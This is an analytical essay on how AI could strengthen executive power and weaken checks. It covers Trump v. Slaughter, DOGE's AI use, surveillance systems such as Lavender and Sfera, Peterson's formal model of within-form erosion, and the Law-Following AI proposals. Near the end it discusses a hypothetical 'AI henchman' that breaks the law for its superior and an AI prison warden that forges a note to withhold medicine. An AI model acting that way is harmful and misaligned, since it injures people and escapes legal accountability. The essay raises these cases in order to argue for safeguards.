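The law on presidential control has also changed. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not require the president to show cause before removing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The case arose from Trump's dismissal of Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed such requirements since 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the for-cause protections for governors of the Federal Reserve.

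The Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officers and ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that the Court made no exception for the civil service.

Even a broad reading would not solve Truman's problem, because a president who can dismiss anyone still has to know whom to dismiss. Rozenshtein made this point to Goldsmith on the day the Court heard the case, and he correctly expected *Humphrey's Executor* to fall. AI could supply that information. It could also make the unresolved question about civil servants less important, because a law protecting a civil servant from dismissal no longer checks the president if software takes over that person's job.

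The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. Several people would then still have to make the decision, even if software did all the staff work. But Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto attempts to reduce the agencies' powers, and a president could veto these rules too.

### DOGE and the federal workforce

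Rozenshtein's main evidence that this has begun concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led in early 2025. In January the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sent federal employees an email titled "Fork in the Road" that offered them deferred resignation. In February it asked them to list five things they had done in the past week. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify replies to the first email, and used AI to judge from replies to the second whether each person's work was "mission critical".

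The original reporting on the second email supports a weaker claim. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, an NBC News story from February 2025, cited three sources who described a plan to put the replies into a language model. In July, OPM director Scott Kupor said AI use had been "very light" and mostly for summaries, according to FedScoop's *OPM's Scott Kupor*. He had started the job that month, so he may not have known everything that happened before. Rozenshtein later told Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far DOGE had got.

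The evidence is better on how few people the project needed. OPM's new leaders arrived on 20 January and could email the entire federal workforce four days later. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) describes how a specialist added a file of names and addresses from a personnel database to a script on a workstation. The same workstation ran scripts to analyse the replies. Two internal boards should have reviewed the system first, but only the chief information officer and the acting director approved it. OPM answered that the boards were only advisory and that the need was urgent.

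The auditors met resistance too. Officials interrupted two demonstrations of the system, and OPM missed the deadlines for all eight requests for information. The system was ordinary software, and the audit does not establish what part AI played. Still, a few people who controlled a database had bypassed colleagues whose job was to slow them down.

AI could have read the replies to the February email, but the project still needed agency heads to cooperate, and some of them slowed it. Musk had announced that anyone who failed to answer would be treated as having resigned. The State and Defense Departments told their staff not to reply, and so did FBI director Kash Patel, a Trump loyalist. OPM then told agencies that answering was voluntary, and ended the exercise in August.

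A more serious allegation concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In April 2025, the Reuters article *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers there that DOGE was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. Reuters could not confirm that such a system was in use. The EPA denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE but did not directly address the alleged surveillance. One manager reportedly warned staff to be careful what they typed, so the rumour alone may have discouraged dissent.

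Scheppele worried about DOGE for similar reasons in her Democracy Now! interview. She said Musk's team had gone first to the "nerve centers" that handle federal personnel, payments, buildings and computers. The team seemed to be building a central dashboard from which the White House could direct agencies without going through Senate-confirmed officials. She compared this to Orbán's concentration of power in the prime minister's office, but admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what the team had done. She advised officials to stay until they were forced out and to "create friction in the system". Scheppele herself links centralized data to autocracy, but she did not mention AI in the interview, so extending her argument to AI is an inference.

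### AI surveillance in democracies and autocracies

Governments have gone further in using AI to watch the public. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

| System | Where | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Licence-plate cameras |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding police suspects |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud |
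| Lavender | Israel, in Gaza | Recommending military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing, mainly of Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments by facial recognition |

They used audits, procurement notices, investigative reports and other public sources to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. At each stage they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they act. They expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in varying combinations.

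This result is less striking than it seems because the researchers left features that restrain abuse for later work, so the comparison could not measure what democracies do better. Their own cases suggest a large difference. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after bias audits, and officials cited data showing that it performed worse than the existing process. By 2022, Moscow police had used Sfera to detain 141 people over protests, and Russia's biometric data law exempts law enforcement from its limits. The study covers only six cases, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them, so it cannot show how common either outcome is.

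According to investigative reports, Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person identified by Lavender, a military AI system, and checked only that the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria of international law. In the United States, police officers must record why they search Flock's license plate data, but their reasons are often too vague to audit. These examples suggest that a human official is not automatically a check. A reviewer who has seconds to decide, or a supervisor who rewards speed, may refuse no more often than a machine would.

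### Hungary's ban on Pride

In Hungary, Orbán's government combined AI surveillance with the kind of lawmaking Scheppele describes. On 18 March 2025 Parliament banned assemblies that violate a 2021 "child protection" law, which restricts minors' access to content about homosexuality. The ban targeted the annual Budapest Pride march. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros, and the police could use facial recognition to identify them. In April a constitutional amendment strengthened the ban's legal basis by placing children's right to protection above every other right except the right to life.

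The police prohibited the march, but Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event that did not need their permission. More than 100,000 people marched on 28 June. The police then said they would not act against participants, but in January 2026 prosecutors charged Karácsony with organizing a banned assembly.

This closely fits autocratic legalism, though applying the term here is an inference. An elected government used a properly enacted statute and constitutional amendment to suppress an assembly its opponents supported. AI had a smaller role than in Rozenshtein's argument, since it would have helped the police identify marchers, but officials would still have decided whether to punish them. Cameras might have identified thousands of people, but fining them all would have been slow and unpopular. The authorities instead prosecuted one prominent opponent, and a government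 with a complete list of violations might be similarly selective.

### Responsiveness and friction

Goldsmith's main objection is that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. He asked why AI that helped a president direct the bureaucracy within the law should lead to dictatorship. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly in *Slaughter*, writing that the president's power to remove officials keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

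Rozenshtein replied to Goldsmith that nobody yet knows how to make AI follow the law reliably, and that a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may express the public's will better than the president alone. The second point will not persuade anyone who accepts Roberts's view. But even on that view, voters and courts need to know what the government is doing, and they often learn it from officials who object. Losing those disclosures is therefore harder to defend than losing officials' disobedience.

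Career officials can also obstruct lawful policies, delaying a directive or misreading it on purpose because they dislike the president who issued it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that removing some of this resistance would bring real benefits, though they disagree with one another about how large a role AI should have in government. Refusing an illegal order is easier to justify than stalling a legal one. In principle, engineers could design AI that refuses illegal orders without stalling legal ones, but the government would have to want such a system.

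Slow adoption may matter more in the near term. Goldsmith doubted that the government had the competence to build a presidential model within three to five years, and O'Keefe and colleagues call the government's adoption of software "famously slow and clumsy". When DOGE used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, experts consulted by ProPublica found that DOGE's code relied on older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Rozenshtein conceded that full control of the executive branch could take a long time, but he thought the government could already build a model to score every asylum application and adjust the model to approve more or fewer, as the president wished.

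## Using AI to weaken checks within the letter of the law

An agency that uses a model to score asylum applications has to set a cut-off for turning probabilities into decisions, choose which doubtful cases a person will read, and keep records that a court can follow. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Andrew Peterson (2026) of the University of Poitiers argues that these arrangements can later help a different government weaken the checks on its power. Peterson himself makes the link to autocratic legalism, citing Scheppele's 2018 essay. He thinks that she and others have documented the legal manoeuvres of such governments well, but that scholars have said less about how standard administrative procedures make these manoeuvres easier to find and repeat.

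### A boundary that insiders can learn

Peterson writes about within-form erosion, the weakening of checks through actions that each pass legal or administrative review. Constitutions and statutes leave it unclear whether many actions are allowed. An agency must still decide each case, so its review procedure passes some of these actions and flags others to be delayed, revised or blocked. A stable boundary between the two makes it easier for outsiders to hold the agency to account, but officials who work with the procedure every day also learn what passes. If a leader with illiberal aims wins an election, he inherits the procedure and can choose contested actions that pass review and also shift power to him.

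Peterson accepts that any standardized procedure creates a boundary of this kind. He thinks generative AI makes the problem worse because agencies can use it for many tasks, and because they need thresholds, standard reasons and records to defend its uncertain outputs. Agencies also have too few people to review every doubtful case. As an agency sends more decisions through AI, it has to leave fewer to individual judgement.

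A leader might want to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, he would need many officers to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons. With an inherited AI system, he would need far fewer, and he could learn from its review procedure which decisions look lawful.

### The model

In the model, governments first set safeguards, then agencies adopt AI under pressure to save money, and finally a new executive takes over, who may or may not be an autocrat. Peterson uses four main quantities:

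- Scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review.
- Codification, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agency has turned review into fixed, repeatable criteria.
- Safeguards, r, are the institutions that limit abuse of the review process.
- Overt-abuse risk, F0, is the probability that an autocrat brings about democratic failure by plainly illegal means.

By democratic failure he means that elections may continue, but courts and other overseers can no longer reliably stop or reverse what the executive does. He then defines the intensity of within-form erosion:

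μ = μ0(r) + η(r)xs

Here μ0 is the vulnerability that would exist without standardized AI review, and η sets how much such review adds. Stronger safeguards lower both. Scale and codification multiply each other because a larger system offers more decisions to exploit, and fixed criteria make a tactic that works in one place more likely to work in another. Peterson treats successful moves as rare, independent events, so the probability that none succeeds is exp(−μ), and the probability that at least one does is 1 − exp(−μ). An autocrat can also break the law openly, and democracy fails if either route works:

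F = 1 − (1 − F0)exp(−μ)

F applies only once an autocrat holds office. The risk beforehand also depends on how likely an autocrat is to win power.

One result is a critical scale. If p is the highest within-form risk that a society will tolerate, the system becomes too large at

x = (−ln(1 − p) − μ0) / (ηs)

An agency that adds one programme at a time could cross this threshold without any single decision seeming to matter for the constitution.

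Peterson also finds that codification can become harmful. The first rounds expose blatant abuse by creating records that a court or auditor can check. Later rounds expose less abuse but still make the boundary easier to learn. More codification raises total risk once (1 − F0)ηx exceeds the rate at which F0 is still falling.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose μ0 = 0.05, η = 1, x = 0.8 and F0 = 0.6(1 − s)², so that codification reduces open abuse quickly at first and slowly later.

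| Codification s | Overt-abuse risk F0 | Within-form success | Total failure F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Total risk is lowest near s = 0.45. At full codification, open abuse never succeeds, and all the remaining risk comes from actions that pass review. If the highest tolerable within-form risk is one half, the critical scale at full codification is 0.64, and this agency, at 0.8, is above it. Better safeguards that halved η would reduce the lowest total risk substantially, to about 0.32, and the agency could codify further, to about 0.69, before risk began to rise.

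The last result concerns a democratic government that wants to undo the damage after a crisis has pushed agencies to expand AI review past the critical scale. The government will want to keep the records that help auditors and remove the uniform criteria that help insiders. Each further step is at least as burdensome as the one before, and a larger system is harder to untangle, so the government may stop while the risk is still too high. Peterson's proof assumes that the burden of the final steps outweighs their benefit, so it shows when repair will be incomplete but not that this is the usual case.

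### How far to trust it

Peterson estimates none of these quantities from data, so researchers cannot use the model to determine whether a real agency is near its critical scale. He predicts that, after a change of government, contested actions that pass review will be more common where AI review is broad and its criteria are stable, and most common where officials get quick feedback on their proposals. Researchers would need internal agency records to test much of this.

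Some of Peterson's simplifications probably understate the danger. Agencies may share software, so a tactic that works in one could work in several. A leader who weakens the courts by lawful means would also find open abuse easier later. Peterson also assumes that the people who adopt AI do so in good faith and worry about who might inherit it.

But clearer rules may shrink the grey area, leaving a leader fewer contested actions to choose from. Peterson allows for this in an appendix, where he multiplies xs by ω(s), the share of the grey area that a leader can still exploit. Codification then raises within-form risk only while s times ω(s) is growing. He replies that a procedure can determine what an agency will approve without settling what the constitution means, and that no amount of codification removes disputes about values.

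Whether he is right matters a great deal, because total risk in the worked example would fall to about 0.05 if the grey area shrank in step with codification, so that ω = 1 − s. His reply is convincing for broad standards such as "national security" or "the public interest", which officials have interpreted for decades without settling every disagreement. It is weaker for a benefits formula or a filing deadline, where a precise rule can leave almost nothing to argue about.

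The model also covers only part of what Scheppele describes. Orbán had little need to learn the exact legal limits on his power, because he had the votes to change them. Leaders without such a majority, like Kaczyński or Trump, presumably have more reason to work within the procedures they inherit, but they may not bother. OPM's new leaders, for example, bypassed the boards that should have reviewed their email system.

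### Limiting what insiders learn

Peterson's safeguards are meant to make the boundary harder to exploit while keeping the records. A government can limit how many versions of a proposal political officials may submit for review. It can separate the people who evaluate proposals from those who carry them out, so that officials cannot easily turn feedback into policy. It can also speed up remedies, so that a harmful action that passes review does not last long enough to matter. Each safeguard is limited, because courts need time to hear evidence and a review process has to give officials some idea of what the law requires.

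In the model, safeguards change slowly because they depend on statutes, budgets and staff. That assumption looks weaker in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*. If a president can dismiss the members of an independent review body without cause, he can replace them much faster than Congress could rebuild the institution. Peterson wrote before the ruling, so this too is an inference.

### DOGE's deregulation tool

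The US government has already used AI to decide which regulations to repeal. The Washington Post obtained a presentation dated 1 July 2025 on the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to the Post's report, excerpted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, the tool was supposed to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find those the law no longer required. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all regulatory mandates by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

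Some agencies were already using DOGE's AI tool. According to the presentation described in Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that at the Department of Housing and Urban Development the tool made decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks, or more than 75 a day.

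Faster drafting does not in itself evade a check. An elected government may repeal rules it dislikes, and American courts can set aside a repeal that is arbitrary or contrary to law. If the tool misinterprets a statute, a judge can correct the mistake like any other legal error.

The number of proposed repeals is more troubling. The presentation listed about 100,000 rules for elimination, and opponents could have examined only a small part of that list in the roughly six months DOGE allowed. Some unlawful repeals might survive because nobody had time to challenge them. This would strain the remedies Peterson relies on, but his mechanism also requires officials who have learned the criteria of an existing review system and choose repeals to fit them.

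The tool's criterion also resembles legalism, since it depends on whether a statute requires a rule, regardless of what the rule does. The project weakened checks if it removed rules that keep the executive accountable, such as a requirement that an agency explain its decisions, but not if it removed only rules like labelling standards. The comparison with legalism is an inference, and a wish to deregulate is not evidence of an illiberal aim.

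### Rule of law and rule by law

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues more broadly in her 2024 book *Algorithmic Rule by Law* that algorithmic regulation in the public sector "erodes the rule of law", in the words of its subtitle. *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?* (Papadaki, 2025) describes the book as an account, focused on the European Union, of how AI in administrative decisions may undermine democratic principles. "Rule by law" usually means that a government uses law as a tool without being bound by it. This is close to Scheppele's picture of a legalistic autocrat, though the comparison is an inference.

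Papadaki distinguishes "thin" and "thick" views of the rule of law, which roughly resemble legalism and liberal constitutionalism. An automated system might meet the thin requirements, such as clear and stable rules, better than human officials, because it can apply a rule the same way every time. A government could still use it to violate the equality and human rights that a thick view demands.

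She is nevertheless hopeful about AI, because language models could explain proposed policies to citizens who have little time, and help them deliberate and organize. Citizens who understood a measure sooner could also contest it sooner, which would be one of Peterson's safeguards. But they still wouldn't know the internal criteria that officials had learned by using them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

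*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building obedience to law into government AI agents themselves, so that they serve their superiors only within the law. The paper warns against the "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever the benefit to its superior outweighs the risk of getting caught. Current models can already read statutes and reason about them, so the paper advises against writing a short list of legal rules into the software. An agency would have to show that an agent reliably follows the law before using it in a sensitive post.

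They illustrate the need for law-following agents with the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. He could not sue an AI warden that did the same, because the statute covers only a "person", and a state with strong immunity might not be liable either. A law-following agent would prevent the injury by refusing to withhold the medicine.

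The case for such agents is strongest in government. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

Orbán's early laws are a harder test than the prison. If a parliament lowers the retirement age for judges by the proper procedure, an agent that follows the law will process the retirements. It might process them more readily than human officials, some of whom would object to a lawful order on other grounds. Similarly, total risk in the worked example is still 0.57 at full codification, where F0 is zero, as if every agent refused every illegal order.

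O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many immoral actions are legal, and they do not claim that obeying the law will always be enough. They prefer law to values chosen by AI companies because democratic law has more legitimacy, and they point out that American legislation needs the agreement of several bodies with different electorates. That argument is much weaker where one party can rewrite the constitution alone, as Fidesz could.

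They leave open several questions that also bear on measures that are valid in form, including how an agent should decide what the law requires when lawyers disagree. The agent could predict how a court would rule, but they would forbid it to base that prediction on bribing or intimidating the judges. A government can also change a court's rulings by lawfully appointing new judges. An agent that predicted the rulings of Hungary's Constitutional Court might have refused to help force the country's judges into early retirement while the court was still independent, and agreed to help with a similar change after Fidesz had captured it.

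A president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It is unclear whether Congress could require agents to disregard an interpretation they judged wrong. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to prevent biased opinions from permitting harmful uses of AI.

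The workshop report raises the question of whether an agent should follow the text of a law or its purpose. An agent that considered purpose might refuse to use a valid power in a way that defeated the reason for granting it. The report also describes a suggestion that AI systems could owe duties to the general public, or even to "the Constitution". Either approach could catch some measures that are lawful only in form, but it would also let software overrule elected officials on disputed questions. The 2025 article warns that agents acting on very unorthodox readings of the law could destabilize the legal order.

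Testing agents for obedience to law could create a new version of Peterson's problem. If every government agent had to pass the same test, officials would gradually learn which orders the agents refused and which they carried out. Refusing illegal orders would still block the cruder forms of abuse, and a leader who had to stay within the law would often move more slowly, so this problem is not a reason to prefer henchmen.

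### AI for courts and legislatures

If AI strengthens the executive most, Congress and the courts may need AI of their own. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise questions about this in their research agenda but do not yet offer a plan. They ask whether AI could help Congress draft and negotiate bills quickly, and whether government systems could send real-time updates to its committees or answer its subpoenas automatically. An AI auditor might also inspect the executive's systems without revealing secrets. They also ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. Judges with expert AI tools might have less reason to defer to an agency's expertise.

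In Peterson's terms, these tools would speed up remedies and reduce the advantage insiders gain from working with the review process every day. An auditor that could examine thousands of decisions might notice a pattern that no single case reveals. This would be especially useful when officials weaken checks while following the letter of the law, because each action looks acceptable on its own.

Such tools would help only if the institutions wanted to use them, and O'Keefe and colleagues themselves describe Congress as driven by partisanship and not united in defending its own powers. Faster drafting can also help governments that want to weaken checks, and AI would have let Fidesz rewrite Hungarian law even sooner.

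If all government agents followed judicial rulings automatically, one district judge could change how every agent in the country behaved, and presidents would have even more reason to want sympathetic judges. The 2025 article proposes that three judges drawn at random from around the country hear such disputes first. Random selection would reduce the influence of any one judge, but it would do little against a government that had appointed most of the judges in the pool.
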